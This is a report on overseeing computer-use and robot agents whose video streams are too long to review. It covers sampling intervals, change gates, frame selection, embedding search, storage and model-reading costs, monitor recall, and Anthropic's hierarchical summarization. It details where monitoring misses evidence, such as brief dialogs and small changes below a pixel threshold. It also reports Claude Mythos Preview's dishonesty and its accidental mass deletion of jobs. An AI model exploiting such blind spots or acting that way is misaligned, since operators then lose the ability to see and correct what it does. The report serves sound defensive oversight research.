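# Overseeing AI agents whose video and screen input is too long to review in full

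## What these agents perceive and why it cannot all be reviewed

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Embodied agents are AI systems that control a physical body, such as a robot or a car, using cameras and other sensors. Both take in imagery for as long as they work, and that imagery is often the best evidence of what an agent did, such as which warning was on the screen when it clicked or how close a robot's arm came to someone's hand. Operators and auditors want to check this evidence for misbehaviour, which here means any action the user or operator would object to, whether it comes from error, outside manipulation or the agent's own aims. But one agent can produce hours of imagery a day, and neither people nor the AI models that assist them can look closely at everything a large group of agents produces. Reviewers therefore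 work from a reduced version, and the quality of oversight depends on what the reduction leaves out and how often that includes evidence of misbehaviour.

In this report, the stream is the continuous screen or camera imagery during an agent's work, whether or not the agent looks at all of it. A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions on one task. A record is anything saved from either for later checking, and it is lossy if the original stream can't be fully recovered from it.

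The problem became a practical one only recently. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, dates the first fully functional commercial computer-use agents to the releases of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of computer use in Copilot, its AI assistant, partly so that Copilot could work in old software that can be operated only through its graphical interface. Copilot asks for approval before it takes control of an application, but users can choose to always allow a given application, after which nobody needs to be watching. Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a podcast interview with two of OpenAI's computer-use product leads, lists procurement, financial reconciliation and market research as tasks that firms hand over to agents. The two leads also say that the agents now work faster than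 an ordinary person. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, a reviewer watching in real time has to follow more actions per minute than a human colleague would produce.

### Observe, reason, act

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the loop that current computer-use agents run. Software takes a screenshot and passes it to a model along with the history of the task. The model chooses one action from a short list: click, type, scroll, wait, or declare the task done. The software carries out the action, pauses briefly and takes the next screenshot. One turn usually lasts three to five seconds, so an hour of work at that rate produces 720 to 1,200 screenshots, and the agent does not see what happens between them. The model keeps only the most recent screenshots in its working input.

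This design assumes that the screen changes only when the agent acts. The usual mathematical description does the same, since the computer's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. In *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead describe a state that keeps changing between decisions and jumps when the agent acts. They also treat looking as an action, in which the agent chooses a time window and receives what the screen showed during it. They had short-video apps in mind, but the description fits a robot or a car even better, because a car keeps moving while its controller computes. An embodied agent therefore needs a steady supply of camera frames. Some of its errors cause damage before any later review can begin, so robots also need monitors that run while they act.

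### From screenshots to continuous video

The two kinds of agent are starting to converge. In February 2026 Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, presented FDM-1, a computer-use model that takes in video at 30 frames per second instead of separate screenshots. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the company built it. Contractors labelled 40,000 hours of screen recordings with the key presses and mouse movements behind them. The company used these recordings to train a model to infer actions from what appears on screen (if a "K" appears in a text box, someone probably pressed K), and that model then labelled 11 million hours of screen video. FDM-1 learned from the labelled video to predict the next action from earlier frames and actions. After training on less than an hour of driving examples, it also steered a real car around a block in San Francisco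 by pressing arrow keys. This was a company demonstration and does not prove that the model can drive safely. The company has since raised $75 million, partly to scale up this line of models, as *A Brief Fundraising Update* reports.

FDM-1 also produces no written reasoning before it acts, only key presses and mouse movements. Reviewers of a model like this have little to examine except its actions and the stream, whereas with an agent that reasons in text they can at least read the text.

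A more compact way of feeding pictures to a model made the video approach feasible. Models process text, images and sound as tokens, small units into which software first converts the input, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Standard Intelligence's video encoder, which turns frames into tokens, fits about 1 hour 40 minutes of video at 30 frames per second into a million tokens, or under six tokens a frame. According to the company, ordinary vision-language models, which take in images and text, use a million tokens on a single minute, or more than 550 a frame.

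The comparison probably somewhat overstates FDM-1's advantage. Google counts 258 tokens for a video frame in its Gemini models, or 66 at low resolution, so a minute at 30 frames per second would come to about 460,000 or 120,000 tokens. FDM-1's encoder would still use between 12 and nearly 50 times fewer tokens. It is unclear whether this would help a reviewer, because the company tested the encoder on transcribing text, reconstructing frames and predicting actions, but did not report a test of whether the compressed video retains the details that would reveal misbehaviour.

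### Storing, reading and watching

There can be too much video to store, too much for a model to read or too much for people to watch, and a firm reaches these limits at very different volumes. The comparison from here on uses a hypothetical firm that runs 1,000 agents for 8 hours a day each. Together, the agents produce 8,000 hours of stream a day, which is 864 million frames at 30 per second or 5.76 million screenshots at one every five seconds.

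Storage is the least restrictive limit. Microsoft estimates that a one-hour recording of a Teams meeting takes 400 megabytes. Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* gives a similar figure of about 330 megabytes an hour, based on 90 million hours of video on a 30-petabyte cluster. The company priced Amazon's cloud storage at $21 per terabyte a month in 2025, and Stanford University lists a cheaper service at $5.70. Keeping an hour of screen video for a year therefore costs between about 3 and 10 cents. Standard Intelligence reduced the price to about $1 per terabyte a month by using its own hardware, but it could tolerate losing 5% of its training videos, a loss that would be unacceptable in an archive of evidence.

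These prices assume the video is stored with lossy compression, which discards some detail. Uncompressed video of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen at 30 frames per second takes up roughly 670 gigabytes an hour, and at that rate the example fleet would fill the whole 30-petabyte cluster in under six days.

Having a model read the video costs more. By default, Google's software passes the model one frame per second, with sound, which comes to about 300 tokens per second of video at high resolution and 100 at low. An hour of video is therefore about 1.08 million tokens at high resolution or 360,000 at low. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens until the end of December 2026 and $1.50 after that, so reading an hour of video once currently costs 81 cents at high resolution or 27 cents at low, before the charge for the model's reply. Google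 lists a lighter model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.30 per million. The most expensive Gemini 4 models cost $4 per million, or a little over $4 for an hour of high-resolution video if they count tokens in the same way.

| One day of the fleet's stream (8,000 hours) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Storing it for a year at 400 MB an hour | $220 to $810 |
| One reading by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1 frame per second, low resolution | $2,200 |
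| The same at high resolution | $6,500 |
| One reading of all 30 frames per second, at 258 tokens a frame | $167,000 |
| People watching all of it in real time, at an assumed $20 an hour | $160,000 |

The last two rows are close. Model review looks cheap compared with human review mostly because the model skips 29 of every 30 frames. Reading every frame with an ordinary encoder would cost about as much as paying people to watch.

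The model also sees the frames that remain in less detail than it would see still screenshots. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, the software cuts a large still image into tiles of 258 tokens each, so a full-size screenshot takes six tiles, while a video frame gets the equivalent of one. An hour of full-size screenshots taken every five seconds comes to about 1.1 million tokens, almost the same as an hour of high-resolution video at one frame per second. A reviewer can therefore have 720 sharp images or 3,600 coarse ones for about the same money, and the choice matters when the screen is full of small type. A million-token context window holds up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution, so the model has to read an agent's eight-hour day in at least three pieces at low resolution or eight at high. If the agent departs in the afternoon from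 an instruction it was given in the morning, no single pass covers both.

Human attention is by far the tightest limit. If a reviewer can watch attentively for six hours a day, the fleet needs about 1,330 reviewers, which is more than its number of agents. Reviewing only screenshots helps, but at one second each, 5.76 million screenshots still take 1,600 hours, a day's work for about 270 reviewers.

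Reviewers may not need to watch all the footage. Yao and colleagues gave people and models 499 tasks on feeds of short videos, and people succeeded on 94% of them while watching about 10% of the footage. On the group of tasks most similar to oversight, which included screening a feed for a stated policy violation, they watched 17.5%. At that rate the fleet would need around 230 reviewers. That is far fewer than full review would require, but the estimate is probably too low, because those people knew which violation they were looking for and a reviewer of agents often does not. The best model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, watched slightly more of the footage than people did, about 12%, and succeeded on 69% of the tasks. Newer models may well do better.

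Google now sells a mode that makes a similar saving by letting the model move around the video and load only the parts it judges relevant. The company reports that the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and gives slightly better answers. The trade site PPC Land points out that cost fell by less, 66%, possibly because the model spends extra tokens on reasoning about where to look. The mode is attractive for a reviewer with a specific question, but a reviewer who wants to know whether anything at all went wrong would be relying on a model to choose the evidence before it has seen most of the video.

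### Measuring what gets through

In practice, a model reads a great deal of material and people look at what it flags. Such a model is a monitor, which is any model or program that reads a record or live stream and flags suspected misbehaviour. Two measures of a monitor's performance are recall, the share of bad cases it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

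Recall and false positive rate are hard to interpret without each other and some idea of how common misbehaviour is. The fleet's day can be divided into 8,000 one-hour recordings. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of them contain misbehaviour. A monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 72 of the 80 and also flags about 158 harmless recordings. Reviewers then have 230 hours to watch, which is enough work for 38 people, and fewer than a third of the flags are genuine. If only 8 recordings contain misbehaviour, the same monitor catches about 7 and still flags about 160 harmless ones, so even a low false positive rate can use up most of the reviewers' available time.

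These figures apply only if the misbehaviour was visible in the recording. For example, an agent in an accounts department might click past a dialog box warning that a supplier's bank details have changed. A monitor or reviewer can catch this only if the recorder captured a frame while the dialog was on the screen and compression left its text legible. If a model summarised the recording, the summary must also mention the dialog. Some rule or person must then select that part of the record for checking, and the monitor or reviewer must notice what is wrong. Some systems select before they summarise, and some do not summarise at all.

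Each stage of the process keeps some share of the cases that reach it, and the product of these shares is the recall of the whole process. If capture, compression, summarisation, selection and noticing each keep 90% of the cases that reach them, the whole process catches 59%. A test that gives a monitor a complete and legible record measures only noticing, the last stage.

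## Which frames are kept and how they are compressed

The capture interval, the time between two stored frames, limits what every later stage can find. If a recorder stores a frame every D seconds, an event that starts at a random moment and stays on screen for d seconds has a min(1, d/D) chance of being recorded. This is because the next capture is equally likely to come at any point in the following D seconds, and it shows the event only if it comes within the first d. At a five-second interval, a notice that stays up for one second has a 20% chance of appearing in the record, and anything that lasts five seconds or more is certain to appear.

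Recurring problems are easier to catch. If the same one-second notice appears on five separate occasions, the chance that at least one frame shows it is 67%. But a reviewer sometimes needs two frames of the same event, for example to see which way something moved. That is possible only if the event lasts longer than the capture interval, and a seven-second event recorded every five seconds appears in two frames only 40% of the time. To be sure of catching every one-second notice, the example fleet would have to store a frame every second, or 28.8 million frames a day instead of 5.76 million.

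The formula assumes that events and captures are timed independently, which is often false for an agent's own screenshots. In Li and Shi's set-up, the software waits two seconds after each action before taking the next screenshot. If a confirmation appears as soon as the agent clicks and fades after one second, its chance of being captured is zero, not 20%. A dialog box that stays open until someone closes it will always be captured. A recorder that runs on its own clock avoids this problem.

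### What agents miss between screenshots

Li and Shi list three kinds of content that agents miss when they look only once every three to five seconds: notifications and dialogs that close by themselves, continuous media such as videos and changing slides, and sound. They add a fourth kind that a recorder should ignore, such as loading spinners and blinking cursors. These carry no information, but any simple comparison of consecutive frames detects them as changes.

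The Agent-Computer Observation Interface is a layer of software between the screen and the agent's model. It samples the screen about three times a second and passes up to five extra frames, called keyframes, to the model at each step. It also transcribes speech and has the model briefly describe whatever is new. These descriptions stay in the model's input after the software removes older images to save space.

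To test the layer, Li and Shi built DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks that depend on something moving, disappearing or being audible. In one task the agent has to accept a cookie notice before it vanishes, and in another it has to follow a meeting with slides. With the layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 38% to 82%, GPT-5.4's from 37% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 21% to 69%. The smallest gain, 9 points for Gemini 3 Flash, was not statistically significant.

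Of Claude's 44-point improvement, 19 points came from better-organised input, which included a list of the elements on the page, rather than from seeing more. On 12 further tasks that used real texts and terminal recordings, Claude solved 11 both with the layer and without it.

The most interesting result for the design of a recorder is that Claude did about equally well however the frames were chosen. Li and Shi compared five methods: one frame per second, three frames per second, random frames, frames in which enough pixels had changed, and frames that differed in content according to CLIP, a model that represents images by their meaning. Claude's success rate was between 56% and 58% with all five, and the differences were well within what chance would produce.

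Adding written descriptions of the frames made a much larger difference, raising Claude's success rate from 64% to 82% when speech transcription was already in place. When the model wrote the descriptions but the software deleted them before the next step, the rate was 74%. Describing the frames may have helped about as much as keeping the text, although the 10-point gain from describing alone was not statistically significant.

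The choice of frames may still matter for a monitor, because these results came from agents whose tasks determined what to look for. The frame budget was also generous. Up to five frames from a step of a few seconds is roughly one per second, and most of the relevant content probably stayed visible for longer than that, in which case the capture formula predicts that every method will find it. A monitor limited to one frame every ten seconds could miss content that is visible for less time than that, so its choice of frames could matter more.

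Adding frames can even make a model perform worse. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate was 12 percentage points lower with the keyframes than without them. Images of random noise lowered it by about as much, so the number of images seems to have been the problem. The text can also cause errors, because a number that the model misreads stays wrong in every later step.

### What a change gate drops

A change gate stores a new frame only if enough of the picture has changed. Li and Shi's software uses one by default, skipping a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels differ from the last captured frame. The check takes less than a millisecond, and a still screen produces no frames. In their runs with Claude, only 28% of steps produced a keyframe.

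On a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels, 1% is about 9,200 pixels, or a square with sides of 96 pixels. The table compares some typical changes with this threshold. The sizes are illustrative, and the shares are upper limits because some pixels in the area may not change.

| Change on the screen | Area in pixels | Share of the screen | Passes a 1% gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticked checkbox | 20 × 20 | 0.04% | No |
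| A different ten-digit account number | 100 × 16 | 0.17% | No |
| A one-line status message | 300 × 24 | 0.8% | No |
| A notification banner | 400 × 60 | 2.6% | Yes |
| An advert that plays a video | 300 × 250 | 8.1% | Yes |
| A dialog box | 500 × 300 | 16% | Yes |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The gate ignores a change to an account number, which determines where the money goes, but stores many frames of the advert. It showed a similar bias in the test runs, passing 84 frames in ten tasks with rotating carousels and seven in ten tasks about notices that disappear by themselves. Carousels change more often, which explains part of the difference. Larger screens make the problem worse if the elements keep their size in pixels. For example, the notification banner in the table would fall below the threshold on a 2560 by 1440 screen.

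Small changes add up because the gate compares each sample with the last frame it stored. An agent that fills in a long form will eventually change 1% of the screen, and the next stored frame will show everything it has entered so far. But if the agent ticks a box marked "share with external contacts" and immediately submits the form, the next stored frame will show the new page. The last stored frame of the form will still show the box empty, so a reviewer who trusts the record will conclude that the agent never ticked it.

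Li and Shi's agents are largely protected from this because they also receive an ordinary screenshot after every action, whatever the gate does. A recorder could likewise store a frame at every click and key press. It would still miss small changes that the agent did not cause, such as a status message briefly displayed by another program.

Lowering the threshold to 0.03% would catch the checkbox, but also every turn of a loading spinner. Measuring the change in meaning filters out the spinner. Using CLIP, Li and Shi found that spinners and blinking cursors moved the image's representation by 0.005 to 0.02, a new dialog box by about 0.08, and a cut in a video by 0.15 to 0.25, so they set the threshold at 0.04. But a ticked checkbox probably moves it no more than a spinner does, in which case a gate of this kind would discard both.

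### Reusing the parts of a screen that stay the same

Screens tend to change in small patches, so software that works patch by patch can save computation without ignoring small changes. *StreamEmbed* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make a screen history searchable. The system turns each screenshot into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. When someone types a question, the system turns that into an embedding too and returns the screenshots with the most similar embeddings. Computing the embedding of a full screenshot took 2.3 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor. At one screenshot every five seconds, that would occupy the processor almost half the time.

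StreamEmbed first reduces the height of a 1280 by 720 screenshot slightly and divides it into 880 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. It drops every block that repeats the one to its left or the one above it, which removes most of the blank areas. Two blocks count as the same if no pixel differs by more than 8 levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, in any colour. With this rule alone, a large blank panel would shrink to almost nothing and distort the embedding, so the system also keeps one block from each uniform area in every three-by-three group of blocks.

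The system then checks whether each remaining block looks the same as that part of the screen did earlier. If it does, the system reuses the intermediate results the model computed then, so the model processes only the new blocks.

The system compares each block with the version the model last processed, not with the previous screenshot. Suppose a panel darkens by 2 levels from each screenshot to the next. A comparison of neighbouring screenshots would never register the change, however dark the panel became. Compared with the last processed version, the difference reaches 10 levels at the fifth screenshot, and the system processes the block again. Other change gates that compare only neighbouring samples can also miss a slow change entirely.

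Reusing a block's stored results introduces small errors, because those results also depend on what the rest of the screen looked like when they were computed. To stop these errors from building up, the system recomputes all the remaining blocks at least every ten screenshots and whenever more than 90% of them have changed. Ko and colleagues also trained the model to produce nearly the same embedding from the reduced screenshot as from the full one.

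The time per screenshot fell from 2.3 seconds to between 0.63 and 0.84. A faster but equivalent way of doing the model's first calculation cut it to about 1.65 seconds, and dropping and reusing blocks produced the remaining reduction. Blocks can be dropped or reused because much of a screen is redundant. In two public collections of screen recordings, 67% and 77% of blocks either repeated a neighbour or had not changed in five seconds.

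#### How well the index finds things

To measure the downsides of the shortcuts, Ko and colleagues built ScreenMemEval, which contains 10,426 questions about 184 hours of screen history. Two of the histories come from people and one from a computer-use agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers included the agent partly because people will want to check afterwards what agents did. A typical question is which return date the user set for a flight, or which site they used to look up hotels.

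The measure is Recall@10, the share of relevant task recordings with at least one screenshot in the top ten results. It describes how well a search works and is separate from a monitor's recall.

Existing open-source tools usually extract the text from each screenshot and index only that. With the same model, a text index reached an average Recall@10 of 64.0, compared with 74.1 for an index of full screenshots. Ko and colleagues attribute the gap to several problems with extracted text. It mixes the relevant words with menu labels and text from other windows, loses the layout that would tell them apart, and omits anything visible only in the image, such as which option is selected or whether a checkbox is ticked. StreamEmbed's shortcuts lower the score much less, by 0.6 to 1.3 points compared with indexing full screenshots using a model trained on the same questions.

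The agent's history was by far the hardest to search. StreamEmbed scored 82.1 and 83.3 on the two human histories but only 57.6 on the agent's, so an auditor asking about the agent's work would often not find the right recording in the top ten. Even this score may overstate how well the search would work for oversight, because any screenshot from the right recording counts as a success. The agent's recordings average 71 screenshots, most of which need not show the answer. The questions are also about the tasks themselves, such as what someone bought or when, and a question about something that should not have happened may be harder to match.

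The index is small. A computer that captures its screen every five seconds for eight hours a day produces 2.1 million screenshots a year, and their full embeddings take up 8.6 gigabytes. Ko and colleagues store the full embeddings on disk and keep only a 64-byte code for each screenshot in memory, or 0.13 gigabytes for the year. A search uses the codes to find the 1,000 best candidates, then ranks them with the full embeddings. This scored the same as searching all the full embeddings and took about a tenth of a second even with five years of simulated history. For the 1,000 agents in the example fleet, a year's codes would need about 130 gigabytes of memory and the embeddings about 8.6 terabytes of disk.

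An index of this kind helps people find evidence, but the operator also has to keep the screenshots as the evidence itself, because nobody can read an account number off an embedding.

### Why robot video saves less

Ko and colleagues ran the same redundancy test on natural video and found that only 6% to 19% of the blocks were redundant. The lowest figure, 5.7%, came from cameras that people wore while working in a kitchen, which is probably the closest of their sources to what a mobile robot sees. Nearly every pixel changes whenever the wearer's head moves. About 830 of the 880 blocks in each kitchen frame would be new, compared with about 215 in the agent's screen history. A model that reads robot video would therefore have to process almost every block of every frame.

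The problem should be smaller for a fixed camera above a robot arm, because the background is still, though Ko and colleagues give no separate figure for fixed cameras. Camera motion also affects storage less than reading, because ordinary video compression can describe a block as a shifted copy of an earlier one, while StreamEmbed's reuse requires the block to stay in the same place.

Keeping fewer frames is the obvious way to reduce the amount of robot video, but it removes information about motion. In *The Escalator Problem*, Zhang (2025) showed leading models videos of escalators, and the models often could not tell which way the steps were moving. The frames a model receives are nearly identical, and only the small shifts between them show the direction. Later stages cannot recover the direction once sampling has removed the frames in between.

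Moving patterns that repeat are especially easy to misread from sampled frames. If each step of an escalator takes 0.8 seconds to reach the position of the next one, the escalator will appear to stand still in frames taken 0.8 seconds apart. If the frames are slightly closer together, it can appear to run backwards.

Zhang's essay is a position paper with a few examples from 2025 models, and it does not establish how often models fail this way. But the argument about lost frames holds for any model, and it applies to motion that overseers of robots care about, such as a conveyor belt running, a load slowly slipping out of a gripper or a vehicle creeping forward when it should be stationary. One of Zhang's proposals is to compute the motion from closely spaced frames and give it to the model with the sparse images. A recorder could do the same and store a compact description of the motion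 with the few frames it keeps.

### Choosing frames by their content

If a recorder or monitor can keep only a few frames, it may do better to choose them by content than at fixed intervals. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) present InfoShot, a method that ByteDance uses to moderate videos on TikTok. InfoShot compares frames by their visual features and divides the video into shots, or stretches of similar content. It places a boundary where the frames on each side resemble one another more than they resemble those on the other side. It then keeps two frames from each shot, one typical of the shot and one that stands out from it.

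Zhao and colleagues compared InfoShot with three alternatives. Uniform sampling takes frames at regular intervals, VSUMM groups similar frames and keeps one from each group, and TransNet detects cuts and other transitions. One test used real videos of crimes and violence in which annotators had marked the start and end of each event. Every method could keep one frame for every ten seconds of video, and an event counted as caught if at least one frame fell inside it.

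For the other test, the team inserted a picture into artificial videos for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the budget was one frame per two seconds. The picture matched the colours of its surroundings, appeared against a flashing background, slid in like a curtain or covered only a small part of the frame.

| Share of events caught | Uniform | VSUMM | TransNet | InfoShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real events, 0.1 frames per second | 60.6% | 58.3% | 37.6% | 63.8% |
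| Flash in matching colours, 0.5 frames per second | 11.2% | 74.5% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Flash against a flashing background | 10.0% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 87.1% |
| Flash that slides in | 19.2% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| Flash in a small part of the frame | 11.2% | 9.4% | 10.3% | 65.0% |

The capture formula predicts that uniform sampling will catch between 5% and 10% of these flashes. The measured figures are a little higher, probably in part because the researchers rounded up the number of frames, which matters in videos shorter than 30 seconds.

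The choice of method matters greatly for very short events, which seems to contradict Li and Shi's result. The results probably differ because of how long the events lasted compared with the capture interval. Capturing a frame every second or so catches most things that stay visible for a few seconds, so choosing frames more cleverly adds little. A flash of 0.15 seconds almost always falls between frames that are two seconds apart, and only a method that examines the frames in between can find it. Many of the real events lasted long enough for uniform sampling to catch them, so InfoShot's advantage on the real events was only 3 percentage points.

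TransNet's results show the risk of relying on a specialised method. It was excellent at finding abrupt insertions but missed more than 60% of the real events, because a fight or a theft can begin without a cut. InfoShot was more consistent, but it did worst on flashes that covered a small part of the frame, which were the closest match to a notification in the corner of a screen. Zhao and colleagues did not test InfoShot on screen recordings.

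Before choosing frames, InfoShot also has to process the video densely, at ten frames per second for long videos. It can reduce the number of frames an expensive model processes, but it saves storage only if the recorder keeps the full video temporarily, then deletes the frames InfoShot didn't choose.

#### Choosing frames by their relevance to the task

In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) select frames according to the agent's instruction. Their agent, DynamicUI, receives a video of its own screen. Software sorts the frames into three groups of similar images, a model captions the central frame of each group, and another model scores how relevant that frame is to the instruction. If no frame scores highly enough, the software doubles the number of groups and tries again.

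DynamicUI succeeded on 22.1% of 149 desktop tasks in which something important happens between screenshots, compared with 15.1% for the same base model without the additions. Liu and colleagues credit much of this gain to choosing informative frames, but their breakdown only weakly supports this. With the frame selector as the only addition, the success rate was 17.4%. Regular sampling gave 16.8% with one frame and 16.4% with three, or one or two fewer successful tasks than with the selector. Most of the remaining gain came from a second model that reviewed the agent's progress and gave it advice.

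Selecting frames by their relevance to the instruction is risky for an overseer, because the most important frames may have nothing to do with the task. If an agent told to book a flight opens a folder of personal photographs, a selector that looks for frames about flights will tend to discard the frames that show the folder.

### Storing events instead of frames

Some systems go beyond selecting frames and replace each event's frames with a single entry. *Event-VStream* (Guo, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for models that comment on live video for hours at a time. The system scores each frame using three signals: how far the content has drifted from the current event's running average, how much motion there is, and how badly a small model predicted the frame from the one before. When the score passes a threshold, the system ends the current event and starts a new one.

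The system then averages the embeddings of all frames in the event, with more weight on those near the boundary, and stores the result as one entry. If the new entry closely resembles the previous one, the system merges them. The model writes a comment only when an event ends, or after a long period without one.

Event-VStream follows long videos fairly well. It scored 28.2 out of 100 on a test of real-time video understanding, compared with 17.7 for the system it builds on. On four unedited first-person videos of about two hours each, GPT-5, as the judge, preferred its commentary around 70% of the time. The three signals complement each other. In a separate test, the preference rate was 68% with all three, 47% without the prediction signal, 38% without the content signal and 12% without the motion signal.

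An archive for oversight has different needs, because it must preserve brief incidents and repeated actions. Suppose a robot stacks boxes for five minutes and the system treats this as one event. At two frames per second, the entry is an average of 600 frames. If a person's hand comes within the arm's reach for two seconds, it appears in only four of them. Those frames will carry more weight if the hand moves suddenly enough to trigger a boundary, but otherwise they barely affect the average. Merging similar entries removes more information. If the robot repeats a movement it should have made once, the system may combine the two entries, and the record will no longer show the repetition.

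It would be unfair to judge Guo and colleagues' system by how well it preserves evidence, because they did not design it for that purpose. The danger is that an operator adopts a method like this because it is efficient and performs well on benchmarks, and discovers only after an incident that the average scores hid important failures.

### Compressing before anyone knows the question

Each compression method, including Standard Intelligence's video encoder, keeps the kinds of information its designers chose. A change gate keeps large changes, InfoShot keeps typical and unusual frames, and StreamEmbed keeps whatever helps to answer questions like those in its training set. A good score on any of these goals is some evidence that the method retains useful detail in general, but not that it retains a particular detail nobody thought to include in the goal.

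Overseers often learn what they are looking for only after the recording is made. For example, a supplier might report in March that a payment never arrived, and the auditor would then want to know which account number was on the screen in January. When the screen was recorded, there was no reason to write a rule that treated that small patch of pixels differently from the rest.

The practical approach is to delay choosing which frames to keep for as long as possible. Storage is the cheapest limit on oversight to raise, so an operator can keep the whole stream as ordinary compressed video for a time and use gates, indexes and frame selectors only to decide what a model or a person looks at first. If an unexpected question comes up, the reviewer can go back to the video. For the example fleet, a rolling archive of the last 30 days would hold about 96 terabytes and cost between roughly $550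 and $2,000 a month at the prices given earlier, which is less than the cost of having Gemini 3.8 Flash read a single day's video once at low resolution. The auditor in March would still be too late unless the operator kept the video for longer or had stored a legible frame of every payment form before deleting the rest.

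## Summaries of what the agent did

An operator can find out what is in an archived stream by having a model summarise it as text. Text takes up far fewer tokens than imagery, so a single model can compare events hours or weeks apart. But anyone who reads only the text will miss events that the summarising model failed to detect or left out.

### Summarising the summaries

When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, it expected some kinds of abuse, such as spam and fraud, and assumed that others would emerge later. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for both. Hierarchical summarization means summarising single interactions, then summarising those summaries.

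In the first step, a model reads one interaction, meaning everything sent to Claude in a request plus Claude's reply. With computer use, this can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens, using a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used.

Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window. In the second step, a model reads them together, usually all from the same user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm tier based on definitions and examples in its instructions. The tier determines whether the report goes to a person.

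A staff member then reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others, so that they do not rely only on examples the model picked. If the violation is real, the company can warn or ban the user.

This method can find harm that is visible only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately will give both a low score, and adding up the low scores doesn't reveal the difference. A written summary can record which site and button were involved. A model that reads 300 summaries can then detect that all 300 clicks were on adverts and that the user wasn't testing a site.

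The model is also instructed to flag overtly harmful activity that is not on the list. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the specification did not cover.

The same approach would suit the example fleet. If a model summarised each of the day's 8,000 one-hour recordings in 300 tokens, the summaries would total 2.4 million tokens, which Gemini 3.8 Flash could read for about $1.80. One agent's summaries for a 22-day month would come to about 53,000 tokens, so a model could compare an instruction from the first week with an action in the fourth in a single pass. Producing the summaries would save nothing, because a model would still have to read all the recordings.

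Single events are much harder to preserve than patterns. A 1,000-token monthly report on an agent has fewer than six tokens for each of the 176 summaries it is based on. Something the agent did every day will probably appear in the report, but something it did once will appear only if the first model included it in a summary and the second model classed it as important.

Summaries grouped by user can miss a pattern spread thinly over many users. Clio, another Anthropic system, groups interactions from many users into clusters to show broad trends, but it is not designed to examine one user's activity in depth. The operator of a fleet of agents could group summaries by agent in one report and by supplier in another. The supplier report could show that several agents had each made one odd payment to the same company.

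### What the accuracy ratings cover

To check the first step, Anthropic's staff compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, some from real use and some from the company's own simulated attacks. They rated each summary on a four-grade scale for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it covered everything important), and counted the top two grades as sufficient. Sumers and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to determine whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% were sufficiently complete.

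These are good results for a 2024 model, and current models may do better. But they are averages over what the team calls a diversified sample, with no separate figure for harmful interactions. Suppose 50 of 10,000 interactions are harmful and 98% of the summaries are complete. The 200 incomplete summaries could include those of all 50 harmful interactions or none of them, so recall for harmful interactions could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

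There is some reason to expect summaries to be worse than average in harmful cases. In the accounts department example, a summary might read "the agent paid three invoices in the accounting software". This is true and describes nearly all of the hour, but it omits the only detail that matters, the warning about the changed bank details, which was on the screen for a few seconds.

The usage reports are harder to rate because they contain broader inferences. Staff found them highly reliable in practice, and the team measured the harm tiers against the reviewers' conclusions, but the post gives no figures. Reviewers opened the underlying interactions only when a report already looked suspicious, so their work mainly shows how often a flag is right and provides much less evidence about how many harmful users received a harmless report.

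### Later use on Anthropic's own agents

By August 2025 Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarization to look for harmful cyber activity, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes applying the technique to its own staff's coding agents. Monitors first flag suspicious exchanges with the agents. Filters then discard about 95% of the flags, and hierarchical summarization condenses the rest into around 30 summaries a week for a researcher.

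This order saves a lot of summarising, but the summaries can't recover anything that the monitors or filters have dropped. The company tested the later stages by adding five transcripts from an internal simulated attack to one day's traffic, and four of them reached the end. With only five cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

Among real incidents, the process surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had detected any other way. However, it missed two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, even though the first monitors had flagged both. Anthropic thinks the later stages probably dropped them because those stages focus on the most dangerous scenarios, although the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted.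 The company also regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

The incidents show how a summary tool can be built around a narrow definition of harm. Anthropic designed this process to detect signs of catastrophic risk, and accidentally deleting jobs doesn't fit that category well. A firm mainly worried about expensive mistakes would need different instructions at each stage, and would have to plant mistakes as well as attacks when testing the process.

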